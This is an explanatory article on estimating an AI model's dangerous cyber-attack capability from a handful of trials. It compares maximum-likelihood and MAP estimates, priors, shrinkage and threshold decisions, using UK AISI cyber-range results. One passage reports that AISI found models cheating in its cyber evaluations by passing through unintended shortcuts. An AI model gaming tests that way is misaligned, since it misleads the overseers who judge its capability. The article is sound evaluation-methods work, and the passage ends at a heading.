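# Maximum likelihood or MAP: estimating an AI model's dangerous capability from a few noisy trials

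## What can a few attempts tell us about a model's true capability?

Developers of advanced AI models and government institutes test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks. The evaluators give the model a hard task, let it work without human help, and record whether it succeeds. Because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, they repeat the task, though often only about ten times. They then have to estimate how capable the model is from the number of successes.

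Two standard statistical methods can estimate a model's capability from a few attempts. Maximum likelihood (ML) estimation uses only the test results, and for a simple count of passes it gives the raw success rate. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation combines the results with what the evaluators believed about the model beforehand. The two estimates are nearly the same after thousands of attempts, but after ten they can differ enough to fall on opposite sides of the line between acceptable and dangerous.

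### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published several results of this kind. Some come from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with no login details and must complete a chain of 32 steps that ends in full control of the network. AISI now estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, although the abstract of its earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, gives 14. An attempt passes only if the model completes all 32 steps.

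Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). A newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

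The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also changed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gave AISI's first result as 2 of 10, while AISI's May post gives 3 of 10. The post attributes the higher Mythos score to the new checkpoint but doesn't explain the change in GPT-5.5's score. AISI may have run the test again or rescored an attempt. If it ran the test again, chance alone would be enough to explain the difference, because a model with a constant 25% success rate would get different counts in two sets of ten attempts about four times in five.

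A pass on The Last Ones is limited evidence of a model's capability because the network has no active defenders and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, but left open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Models have since moved well beyond this level. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Results that are all successes or all failures raise problems of their own. The 3-of-10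 result is a better place to begin, because the true success rate could be higher or lower than the observed one.

### From a count to an estimate

Evaluators want to know a model's **true success rate**, θ, which is the share of attempts it would pass if they could repeat the same test without limit. Nobody can observe θ directly. The **threshold**, c, is the level of θ at which the model counts as dangerous. Developers may define their danger levels in words, as with the "Critical" level of cyber capability that OpenAI assigned to GPT-6.2 Astra, but a numerical threshold makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose an evaluator considers a model dangerous if it can finish The Last Ones more than a quarter of the time, so c = 0.25.

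The **likelihood** is the probability of the observed results, seen as a function of the unknown θ. For 3 passes in 10 independent attempts it is

L(θ) = 120 × θ³ × (1 − θ)⁷

where 120 is the number of different orders in which three passes and seven failures can occur. If θ were 0.1, a result of exactly 3 of 10 would have a probability of about 0.06. At θ = 0.3 the probability is 0.27, at θ = 0.5 it is 0.12, and at θ = 0.6 it is down to 0.04. The curve peaks at 0.3, and this peak is the **ML estimate**. For k passes in n attempts it is always k/n. Note how gentle the peak is. The result is only a little over twice as probable under a true rate of 0.3 as under a true rate of 0.5, so the data favour 0.3 without coming close to excluding 0.5.

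A **prior** is a probability distribution over θ that the evaluator fixes before using the results. An evaluator might expect a success rate of around 0.1, and hold that view about as firmly as if it came from ten earlier attempts with one pass. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the **posterior**, the evaluator's distribution over θ after taking the results into account. Here the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood for 4 passes in 20 attempts. Its peak, the **MAP estimate**, is 0.20. Its average, the **posterior mean**, is about 0.23, which is higher because the distribution has a longer tail on the right.

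The move from 0.30 to 0.20 is called **shrinkage**. The prior has pulled the estimate from the raw score towards what the evaluator expected. The more attempts the prior counts for, the further it pulls the estimate, and here it counts for ten, as many as the real data. With a flat prior, which treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally probable, the MAP estimate is 0.30, the same as the ML estimate, although the posterior mean is 0.33. With the threshold c at 0.25, the estimate for Mythos Preview would be just below the threshold under the sceptical prior, while the raw rate is just above it.

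Ten attempts establish little about θ, and a single estimate such as 0.30 or 0.20 doesn't show this. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard and rather cautious way to calculate a range from a count, finds the values of θ at which the observed result would start to look surprising. For 3 passes in 10 attempts, the 95% range runs from about 0.07 to about 0.65. If θ were 0.07, a model would pass three or more times in only about 2.5% of sets of ten attempts, and if θ were 0.65, it would pass three or fewer times equally rarely. The ranges for the other results on The Last Ones are just as wide.

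| Result on The Last Ones | Passes in 10 | ML estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.07 to 0.65 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 | 0.60 | 0.26 to 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.07 to 0.65 |

By itself, the rise from 3 to 6 passes within weeks is weak evidence of any difference in capability between the two checkpoints. If both had the same true success rate, a split of the nine passes at least this uneven would arise by chance 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. AISI has other grounds for calling the newer checkpoint stronger, notably that it passed 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a second range that the earlier checkpoint never finished. But on The Last Ones alone, AISI would need roughly forty attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting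 a real increase in success rate from 0.3 to 0.6 at the 5% significance level.

Cost is part of the reason evaluators don't run forty trials, though perhaps not the largest part. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one full-length range run with Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, at about $85, so forty runs would cost about $3,400. Time is also short. According to Constantin, AISI tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November. The median successful run on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours.

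θ describes a single attempt. Evaluators sometimes instead report pass@k, which *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k tries. An attacker who can retry without penalty may care more about pass@k. A model with a θ of 0.3 would finish The Last Ones at least once in ten tries about 97% of the time. Even with a θ of 0.07, the bottom of the 95% range, it would do so about half the time.

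### Where the noise comes from

The ranges in the table allow for only one source of chance, which is that the model takes a different route on each attempt and some routes reach the end. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions. If the evaluators had written a different but equally good set of tasks, the model would have found some of them easier and some harder, and its average score would have changed. Wang gives the example of two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. Even if both models always give the same answer to the same question, which removes prediction noise, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 5, so the two-point lead is very weak evidence that the second model is better.

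The two sources combine in a simple way. Let D be the variance of the true success rates from one task to the next, and P the average variance of outcomes within a task. With T tasks and K attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

D/T + P/(T × K)

More attempts at the same task shrink only the second term. In an invented family of tasks where a model's true success rates average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, D is 0.09 and P is 0.16. Estimating the model's average rate across the family from ten attempts at one task gives a standard error of 0.33. A thousand attempts at that task reduce the error only to 0.30, while one attempt at each of ten tasks reduces it to 0.16.

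The Last Ones is one task. Data noise doesn't matter for estimating how often a model can finish this particular range, so the 95% ranges above stand. But the range was presumably built to measure how well the model can attack small company networks in general, and for that purpose the 95% ranges are too narrow by an unknown amount. The newer Mythos checkpoint passed 6 of 10 attempts on one range and 3 of 10 on the other, and two ranges are far too few to estimate D. AISI accordingly treats comparisons from its ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons from its suite of narrow cyber tasks, which are short exercises that each test a specific skill. The suite has few long tasks, though, with only six that would take a human expert eight hours or more.

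Wang's results are more encouraging for comparing two models. Similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so much of the data noise cancels when both take the same test. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a comparison that ignores this overlap needs a gap of about 12 percentage points to reach statistical significance. Matching the models question by question and averaging over repeated answers cuts the required gap to between 2 and 4 points. Unfortunately, matching doesn't help an evaluator who needs to know whether θ lies above a danger threshold c. There is no second model taking the same test, so the full data noise remains.

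Repeated runs on the same task also tend to agree with each other, which limits how much they can add. The clearest evidence comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which reanalysed results from METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, for 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. When a model was run repeatedly on the same task, the results were unanimous, meaning all passes or all failures, in 83% of cases. If every run were an independent draw at the success rate predicted by the kind of curve METR fits, about 60% would be unanimous.

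The runs are correlated because they share features of the task that neither its length nor the model's general ability captures, not because one run influences the next. The curve predicts a model's success from the time a task takes humans, so it assigns the same rate to every task of a given length. Suppose a model always passes one hour-long task and always fails another. The curve might assign both a rate of 0.5 and so wrongly predict mixed results on each. Nguyen and Fithian assume that runs are independent given the model's success rate on that exact task.

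How much this matters depends, again, on the question. Ten runs of The Last Ones still count as ten trials for estimating the success rate on that task, as long as nothing else links them, but they count as fewer for estimating ability at tasks of that sort. If ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same task, then n runs carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent trials. In the invented family of tasks above, ρ is 0.36, so eight runs at one task are worth about 2.3 independent trials, and adding more runs can never bring the total above 2.8.

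AISI's results show the same all-or-nothing tendency. Mythos Preview passed every attempt at all six of the longest narrow tasks, and GPT-5.5 passed every attempt at five of them. On Zero Energy, each of the three models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A split such as 3 of 10 may therefore be less common, occurring when a task is near the limit of what the model can do.

Evaluators can run fewer attempts when the answer is already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a software tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough, or once further runs no longer change the uncertainty around it. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, because a single rare success can be what a safety test is meant to detect.

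### Errors that more attempts do not remove

The discussion so far covers only noise, which is as likely to raise a score as to lower it and averages out over enough attempts and tasks. Systematic error, or bias, shifts the score in the same direction every time. It can arise here because θ is defined as the success rate on *the same test*, with the same tools, instructions and limits. Safety depends on the success rate a determined user could achieve, which may be quite different.

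The best-documented bias comes from limits on computing power. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (short fragments of text) a model may read and produce per attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million, and its performance was still improving when it reached that limit, so 0.30 estimates θ at 100 million tokens and probably underestimates θ at 200 million. Under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 failed at least one attempt at one of the six longest narrow tasks. When AISI removed the cap, it solved that task on every attempt.

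McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined the effect more widely, with up to 12 models and seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and cybersecurity. They found that larger budgets raised scores substantially in several of these fields, and that newer models generally performed better at large budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably. A fixed cap can therefore understate a new model's capability by more than it understated the old one's, which makes the old model a less reliable guide for evaluators. But on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, AISI found that every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

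Weak elicitation also makes a model look less capable than it is. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's best performance, for example through better instructions or better software for using tools. AISI says the simple software around the model in its narrow cyber tests lowers success rates. AISI did no specific elicitation work in its tests of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, and expects that it slightly underestimated these models as a result.

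Some errors can push scores upwards instead. AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A pass that a model obtains through an unintended shortcut may be weak evidence of the skill under test. A software fault in the test environment can also spoil all ten attempts, since they all run on the same software. But the evidence on token budgets is the most specific, and it points towards underestimation.

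Neither ML nor MAP estimation corrects for any of this, because both take the recorded passes and failures at face value. Suppose AISI had capped The Last Ones at 20 million tokens. Going by AISI's own evidence, Mythos Preview would have failed all ten attempts. The ML estimate would be 0, and the evaluator with the sceptical prior from earlier would get a MAP estimate of 0.05. The prior raises the estimate slightly, but this has nothing to do with the token limit, and the same prior lowered the estimate from 0.30 to 0.20 when the budget was adequate. More attempts under the cap would make the estimate less accurate. After 1,000 failures, the MAP estimate would drop to 0.001, with a very narrow uncertainty range, even though the model finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts when it had 100 million tokens.

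## When do the two estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold?

Even when the recorded passes and failures are accurate, with no token cap or software fault distorting them, the ML and MAP estimates usually differ. The difference changes the verdict only if the danger threshold c lies between them. For pass counts, an evaluator can work out before running any attempts which results would cause this.

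### Both estimates from one formula

The likelihood of k passes in n independent attempts is proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The usual prior for a success rate has the same shape. It is the **Beta distribution**, Beta(a, b), with a density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. A larger a moves the distribution towards high success rates, a larger b moves it towards low ones, and raising both makes it narrower. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior is proportional to

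θᵏ⁺ᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁻¹

which is another Beta distribution, with parameters k + a and n − k + b. At its peak the slope of its logarithm is zero, so

(k + a − 1)/θ = (n − k + b − 1)/(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the MAP estimate. The posterior mean is simpler, because the average of any Beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of the two. The three estimates are

ML = k/n

MAP = (k + a − 1)/(n + a + b − 2)

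posterior mean = (k + a)/(n + a + b)

The MAP formula holds as long as a and b are both at least 1. It amounts to adding a − 1 imaginary passes and b − 1 imaginary failures to the real results and then taking the raw rate. Let r be the real raw rate, k/n. Let w = a + b − 2 be the prior weight, the number of imaginary attempts, and let m = (a − 1)/w be the prior's own peak, or mode. Then

MAP = (n × r + w × m)/(n + w)

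The MAP estimate is therefore an average of the raw rate, weighted by the number of real attempts, and the prior mode, weighted by the number of imaginary attempts. The previous section's sceptical prior, equivalent to ten imaginary attempts with one pass, is Beta(2, 10).

The flat prior from the previous section is Beta(1, 1). Its weight w is zero, so the MAP estimate equalled the ML estimate. A prior can move the MAP estimate away from the ML estimate only if it gives some success rates higher density than others.

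### The flip condition

The MAP estimate is below the threshold when n × r + w × m is less than c × (n + w). Collecting the real attempts on one side and the imaginary ones on the other gives

n(r − c) < w(c − m)

If the raw rate is above the threshold and the prior mode is below it, the two estimates disagree exactly when

n < w(c − m)/(r − c)

The left side of the first inequality is the model's surplus, meaning how many more passes it achieved than a model exactly at the threshold would average. The right side is the shortfall of the imaginary attempts, meaning how many fewer passes they contain than a model at the threshold would average over the same number of attempts.

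In its first result on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview passed 3 of 10 attempts. With a threshold of 0.2 and a Beta(1, 9) prior, the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. This prior has a mean of 0.1, is highest at θ = 0 and falls steadily as θ increases. It adds eight imaginary failures and no passes. A model at the threshold would average 2 passes in 10 attempts and 1.6 in 8, so Mythos Preview has a surplus of 1 pass and the prior has a shortfall of 1.6. Because the shortfall is larger than the surplus, the MAP estimate is below the threshold, at 3/18, or 0.17, while the ML estimate is above it, at 0.30.

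If the model kept passing at the same rate, the two estimates would soon fall on the same side of the threshold. With 6 passes in 20 attempts, the surplus is 2 and the MAP estimate is 6/28, or 0.21, which is just above the threshold. By the formula, the MAP estimate reaches the threshold at 8 × 0.2/0.1 = 16 attempts. The next table gives the MAP estimate for the same raw rate and threshold under priors of different weight, all with their mode at zero.

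| Result | w = 2, Beta(1, 3) | w = 8, Beta(1, 9) | w = 20, Beta(1, 21) | w = 50, Beta(1, 51) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 15 of 50 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 30 of 100 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 300 of 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Estimates disagree below | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 40 attempts | 100 attempts |

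The gap between the raw rate and the threshold matters as much as the prior weight. With the previous section's threshold of 0.25, a raw rate of 0.3 is only 0.05 above it, and the Beta(1, 9) prior keeps the MAP estimate below the threshold until attempt 40. With a raw rate of 0.21 and a threshold of 0.20, the same prior would keep the estimate below the threshold until attempt 160.

In a test of fixed length, the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold for only a few results. With ten attempts, a threshold of 0.2 and the Beta(1, 9) prior, the ML estimate is above the threshold from 3 passes and the MAP estimate from 4, so they disagree only when the model passes exactly 3 times.

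A prior can also raise an estimate over the threshold. Suppose an earlier model passed half of its attempts, and the evaluator gives that record a weight of ten attempts, which makes the prior Beta(6, 6). If the new model passes 1 of 10, its raw rate is 0.10, but its MAP estimate is 6/20, or 0.30. If the raw rate stayed at 0.10, the two estimates would be on opposite sides of a threshold of 0.2 until attempt 30. Shrinkage is therefore lenient only when the prior mode is below the raw rate. If the raw rate and the prior mode are on the same side of the threshold, the two estimates agree at any number of attempts, because the MAP estimate is a weighted average of the raw rate and the prior mode and so lies between them.

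The analysis so far assumes a single Beta prior. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fits mixtures of Beta distributions to AI test results, which can represent one group of tasks that a model nearly always passes and another that it nearly always fails. With such a mixture as the prior, the posterior can have two peaks, and one more pass can make the MAP estimate jump from one peak to the other.

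### The same belief on another scale

The MAP estimate depends on the scale the evaluator uses to express capability. A common alternative to the success rate θ is its log-odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)). A success rate of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a rate of 0.3 has log-odds of −0.85. Many statistical models that predict success from the features of a task use this scale.

A probability density measures probability per unit of the scale, and the log-odds scale stretches some regions far more than others. The step from θ = 0.01 to θ = 0.02 covers 0.70 units of log-odds, while the step from 0.50 to 0.51 covers 0.04. Probability near zero is thus spread over a longer interval, its density falls relative to the middle of the scale, and the peak shifts. To convert the density, one multiplies it by θ(1 − θ), which raises both exponents of the posterior by one. The new peak, translated back into a success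 rate, is

(k + a)/(n + a + b)

For 3 passes in 10 attempts with the Beta(1, 9) prior, the MAP estimate is 0.17 on the success-rate scale and 4/20, or 0.20, on the log-odds scale, which is exactly on the threshold. Both calculations use the same prior beliefs and the same results. With 4 passes in 13 attempts, the MAP estimate is below the threshold on the success-rate scale, at 0.19, and above it on the log-odds scale, at 0.22.

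The ML estimate doesn't have this problem, because the likelihood is the probability of the results, not a density over θ, so changing the scale of θ doesn't change it. The probability of getting 3 passes in 10 trials is 0.27 whether the model's success rate is written as 0.3 or as log-odds of −0.85.

Bob Carpenter demonstrates the effect in a case study for Stan, a software package for Bayesian statistics. He simulated ten trials, got four successes, and used a uniform prior. The posterior peaked at a success rate of 0.40 on the success-rate scale and 0.417 on the log-odds scale. MAP and ML therefore agree under a uniform prior only if the evaluator finds the peak on the scale where the prior is uniform. Carpenter also ran the log-odds version without the conversion factor and got 0.40 again, but this amounts to using a prior that is flat in log-odds. He concludes that posterior modes are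 "mere side effects of parameterizations". *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) makes the same objection, arguing that there is usually no good reason for an analysis to depend on the scale.

One could try to repair the MAP estimate by agreeing on a scale. MacKay (1998), in *Choice of Basis for Laplace Approximation*, compared two scales for models whose parameters are probabilities, and found that the "softmax" scale could improve on the traditional choice, the probabilities themselves. With only two outcomes, pass and fail, the softmax scale is essentially the log-odds.

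Cerquides (2021), in *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors*, proposes a MAP estimate that is the same on every scale. It measures the distance between two success rates by how easily data can tell them apart, so 0.0 and 0.1 are further apart than 0.5 and 0.6. The peak of a Beta(α, β) posterior is then (α − 0.5)/(α + β − 1). The correction can be large when there is little information. Cerquides shows that for Beta(1.05, 2.05) the peak moves from about 0.045 to 0.26. In the worked example it moves from 0.17 to 0.18. The proposal removes the arbitrary choice of scale, but MAP under a uniform prior no longer equals ML. For 3 passes in 10, it gives 0.32 instead of 0.30.

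### The posterior mean and the median

An evaluator who uses a prior can summarize the posterior by its mean or median instead of its peak, the mode. *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions* (Vehtari, 2021) lists the penalty for error that would justify each summary. The mean is best if the penalty grows with the square of the error, the median if it grows in proportion to the error, and the mode if every miss is equally bad, however small (a zero-one penalty). A zero-one penalty fits safety testing poorly because small errors matter much less than large ones. If the true success rate is 0.30, an estimate of 0.29 does little harm, while an estimate of 0.05 might lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

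Even the zero-one argument for the mode doesn't hold for every posterior. Because θ is continuous, no estimate is exactly right, so statisticians count an estimate as correct if it falls within a small window around the truth, then let the window shrink. *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* (2016) constructs a posterior with a single highest point for which the best estimates never settle within half a unit of that point, however narrow the window becomes. This doesn't happen with a Beta posterior that has one smooth peak, so the formulas above are unaffected.

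The posterior mean is also the probability that the next attempt will pass. Researchers who study AI systems with few trials often choose it. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, predict a system's results on a new benchmark from at most 31 observed outcomes. They write the posterior mean as a weighted average of the raw rate and the prior mean, with the prior counting for a + b attempts. The MAP estimate above is also a weighted average, but it uses the prior mode, which counts for a + b − 2 attempts.

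The two ways of counting how many trials a prior is worth are easy to confuse. Ergun and colleagues set a + b = 2, so their prior is worth two trials in the posterior mean and none in the MAP formula. If the prior mean were 0.1, the prior would be Beta(0.2, 1.8), and 3 passes in 10 would give a posterior mean of 0.27 and a peak of 0.22. The peak is further from the raw rate of 0.3, even though w is zero, because a Beta prior with a below 1 rises without limit as θ approaches 0, and MAP can no longer be read as a weighted average. An evaluator who reports "a prior worth two trials" should therefore state a and b.

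The flip condition also applies to the posterior mean, with the prior mean in place of the mode and a + b in place of w. For a raw rate of 0.3, a threshold of 0.2 and the Beta(1, 9) prior, the posterior mean and the raw rate fall on opposite sides of the threshold when there are fewer than 10 × 0.1/0.1 = 10 attempts. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the posterior mean is exactly 0.2.

A uniform prior is also no longer neutral, because it pulls the posterior mean towards 0.5. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, prove that under a uniform prior the posterior mean ranks models in the same order as their raw averages. But the two estimates can still fall on opposite sides of a fixed threshold. With 2 passes in 11, the raw rate is 0.18 and the posterior mean is 3/13, or 0.23, so a threshold of 0.2 lies between them.

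*Bayesian-Agent* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system in which the two estimates can fall on opposite sides of a threshold. The software keeps a library of reusable instructions, or skills, for AI agents and decides what to do with each skill from a few recorded uses. It compresses a skill after at least three uses if the estimated success rate is 0.72 or higher and certain other conditions are met. The software starts from the equivalent of a uniform prior. A skill with 3 successes in 4 uses has a raw rate of 0.75, which meets the threshold, but its posterior mean is 4/6, or 0.67, which doesn't. If the raw rate stayed at 0.75, the two estimates would disagree until about the fifteenth use.

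The posterior mean also depends on the scale used for averaging. In the worked example, the average of the success rate θ is 0.20, but the average log-odds is −1.48, which converts to a success rate of 0.18. Vehtari and *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* count this as a failure of invariance, and it matters if developers report capability on different scales. Carpenter's case study describes the posterior mean as unaffected because the average of θ is the same whichever scale the software uses internally.

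The posterior median avoids the problem because if half of the probability lies below a success rate of 0.19, half also lies below the corresponding log-odds. The median of a Beta(α, β) distribution has no exact formula in general, but *A closed-form approximation for the median of the beta distribution* (Kerman, 2011) gives a simple approximation, (α − 1/3)/(α + β − 2/3). Its error is less than 4% when both parameters are at least 1, and less than 1% when both are at least 2. *A simple improvement on Kerman's approximation to the median of the beta distribution* (Lyon, 2026) replaces α − 1/3 with (α − 1/6)²/α and treats β in the same way, which cuts the largest error from 3.8% to about 0.2% for parameters of at least 1. Both formulas give 0.19 for the worked example.

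Kerman also notes that when α is greater than 1 and smaller than β, the median lies between the mode and the mean. For a model that fails more often than it passes, the mode is the lowest of the three, so an evaluator who chooses MAP gets the most lenient summary of the posterior.

| Estimate with the Beta(1, 9) prior | 3 of 10 | 6 of 20 | 30 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML (ignores the prior) | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
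| MAP, success-rate scale | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.278 |
| MAP, Cerquides's version | 0.184 | 0.224 | 0.280 |
| Posterior median | 0.190 | 0.227 | 0.280 |
| Posterior mean, and MAP on the log-odds scale | 0.200 | 0.233 | 0.282 |

The posterior median exceeds c exactly when the posterior puts more than half of its probability above c. That share is about 46% here, so the median is below c. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the same calculation to grade steps in a model's reasoning. Vehtari notes that the median's main drawback is that it doesn't extend easily to more than one dimension. This doesn't matter for a single success rate, but it does when a statistical model estimates several quantities at once.

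### Average scores

When a test consists of a few dozen different tasks, the result is usually an average score, and a normal distribution is often an adequate approximation. Suppose the evaluator's prior for the true score is normal with mean μ and variance τ², and that the observed score x equals the true score plus noise with variance σ². The most probable true score, T, balances the pull of the data against the pull of the prior:

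(x − T)/σ² = (T − μ)/τ²

Solving for T gives

T = μ + B(x − μ), where B = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

B is the **shrinkage factor**, the fraction of the observed score's distance from the prior mean μ that remains after shrinkage. With no noise, B is 1 and the score does not move. If noise and prior have equal variance, B is 0.5 and the score moves halfway to μ. The posterior is normal on this scale, so its mode, median and mean are equal.

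The shrunken score is above the threshold only if the raw score is above

c + (σ²/τ²)(c − μ)

An evaluator who uses a sceptical prior in effect applies a higher threshold to the raw score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, the prior mean is 40, τ is 10, and the threshold is 50. On pass-or-fail tasks with a pass rate near one half, a single task has a standard deviation of about 50 points, so the average of 25 independent tasks has a σ of 10. The shrunken score then reaches 50 only when the raw score reaches 60. The required raw score falls to 52.5 with 100 tasks and 50.6 with 400. The Beta formula has the same structure, with w/n in place of σ²/τ², and its MAP estimate exceeds c when r is greater than c + (w/n)(c − m). In this example, the prior has the same weight as 25 tasks.

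Educational testers have used this formula for decades and call it Kelley's regressed score. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, writes it with the average score of all examinees as μ and the reliability of the test as B. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from real differences between examinees. For pass counts with a Beta distribution of true rates, Brennan and Lee (2006), in *Correcting for Bias in Single-Administration Decision Consistency Indexes*, give the reliability as n/(n + a + b), where n is the number of questions. In the worked example this is 10/20, or 0.5, so the regressed score is halfway between the prior mean of 0.1 and the raw rate of 0.3, which gives 0.20, the same as the posterior mean.

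Brennan accepts that regressed scores have smaller errors on average but considers their drawbacks substantial. One is that they are biased. In the example above, a model with a true score of 60, tested many times with 25 tasks each time, would get an average shrunken score of only 50. Another is that each examinee has as many regressed scores as groups they belong to. Similarly, an evaluator could shrink an open-weight AI model's score towards the average for open-weight models, for its developer's models or for all recent models, and get a different estimate each time. Deciding which of these is defensible means deciding where the prior should come from.

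The bias also affects how many models an evaluator would flag as dangerous. Suppose the true scores of 100 models follow the example's prior, with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. About 16 of the models are truly above 50. Noise spreads the raw scores more widely than the true ones, so about 24 models have raw scores above 50. Shrinkage narrows the spread too much, leaving only about 8 above 50. If every model takes a test of the same length, both methods rank the models in the same order and differ only in how far down the ranking they flag models.

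Brennan and Lee found a similar pattern when they estimated how often an examinee would get the same pass-or-fail result on two versions of a test. In one simulation, with 20 questions and a cut score of 12, 77.5% of examinees got the same result on both versions. The estimate was 80.2% from raw scores, 74.9% from regressed scores, and 77.6% from scores shrunk by the square root of the reliability. This last, milder correction works because it gives the scores the same spread as the true scores. In the example of 100 models, it would flag the right number, 16, but some of those flagged might be the wrong models.

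### What more attempts change

As the number of attempts grows, the prior's influence shrinks faster than the noise. For a fixed raw rate, the gap between the ML and MAP estimates is w(r − m)/(n + w), which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, while the standard error of the raw rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With the Beta(1, 9) prior and a raw rate of 0.3, the gap at 10 attempts is 0.13, nearly as large as the standard error of 0.14. At 100 attempts the gap is about half the standard error, and at 1,000 it is about a sixth.

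Ergun and colleagues give a similar calculation for their much weaker prior. Two evaluators who start with prior means of 0.1 and 0.9 will be less than 0.05 apart after the same 31 outcomes. Tironi and colleagues found a similar practical limit for measures of repeated success, such as the chance that a model passes a task several times in a row. When they had fewer trials than the measure required and had to extrapolate, their fitted distributions gave more accurate estimates than direct counting. Once they had enough trials, direct counting was preferable.

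The chance of contradictory verdicts also falls as the number of attempts grows. Under the Beta(1, 9) prior and a threshold of 0.2, the MAP estimate reaches the threshold at 1.6 more passes than the ML estimate, however many attempts the model makes. At each of the following sample sizes, only one pass count puts the two estimates on opposite sides of the threshold: 3 passes in 10 attempts, 5 in 20, 11 in 50 and 21 in 100. If the model's true success rate is 0.3, the probability of getting that count is 27% at 10 attempts, 18% at 20, 6% at 50 and 1% at 100.

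These figures assume that attempts are independent. Repeated runs of one task count for much less when estimating ability across a whole family of tasks. In the previous section's invented family, they are worth at most 2.8 independent trials, however many are run. The worked example needs 16 independent trials before the two verdicts agree, so only new tasks, not more runs of the same one, could bring both estimates to the same side of the threshold.

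More attempts also don't produce a stable verdict for a model whose true success rate is exactly at the threshold. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, prove a similar result for manufacturing, where buyers approve a supplier if a quality index estimated from perhaps 20 to 50 parts reaches a fixed cut-off. If the true index equals the cut-off, the probability of approval approaches 50% as the sample grows. The range of true values for which the verdict is close to a coin toss does narrow with sample size n, in proportion to 1/√n.

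Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 0.2 and a model's true rate is exactly 0.2. After 10 attempts, the ML estimate has a 32% chance of being above the threshold, and the MAP estimate under a Beta(1, 9) prior has a 12% chance. After 1,000 attempts, the chances are 48% and 45%. By then the two estimates nearly always fall on the same side of the threshold, but repeating the whole test could easily put both on the other side.

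## What can be concluded when every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds?

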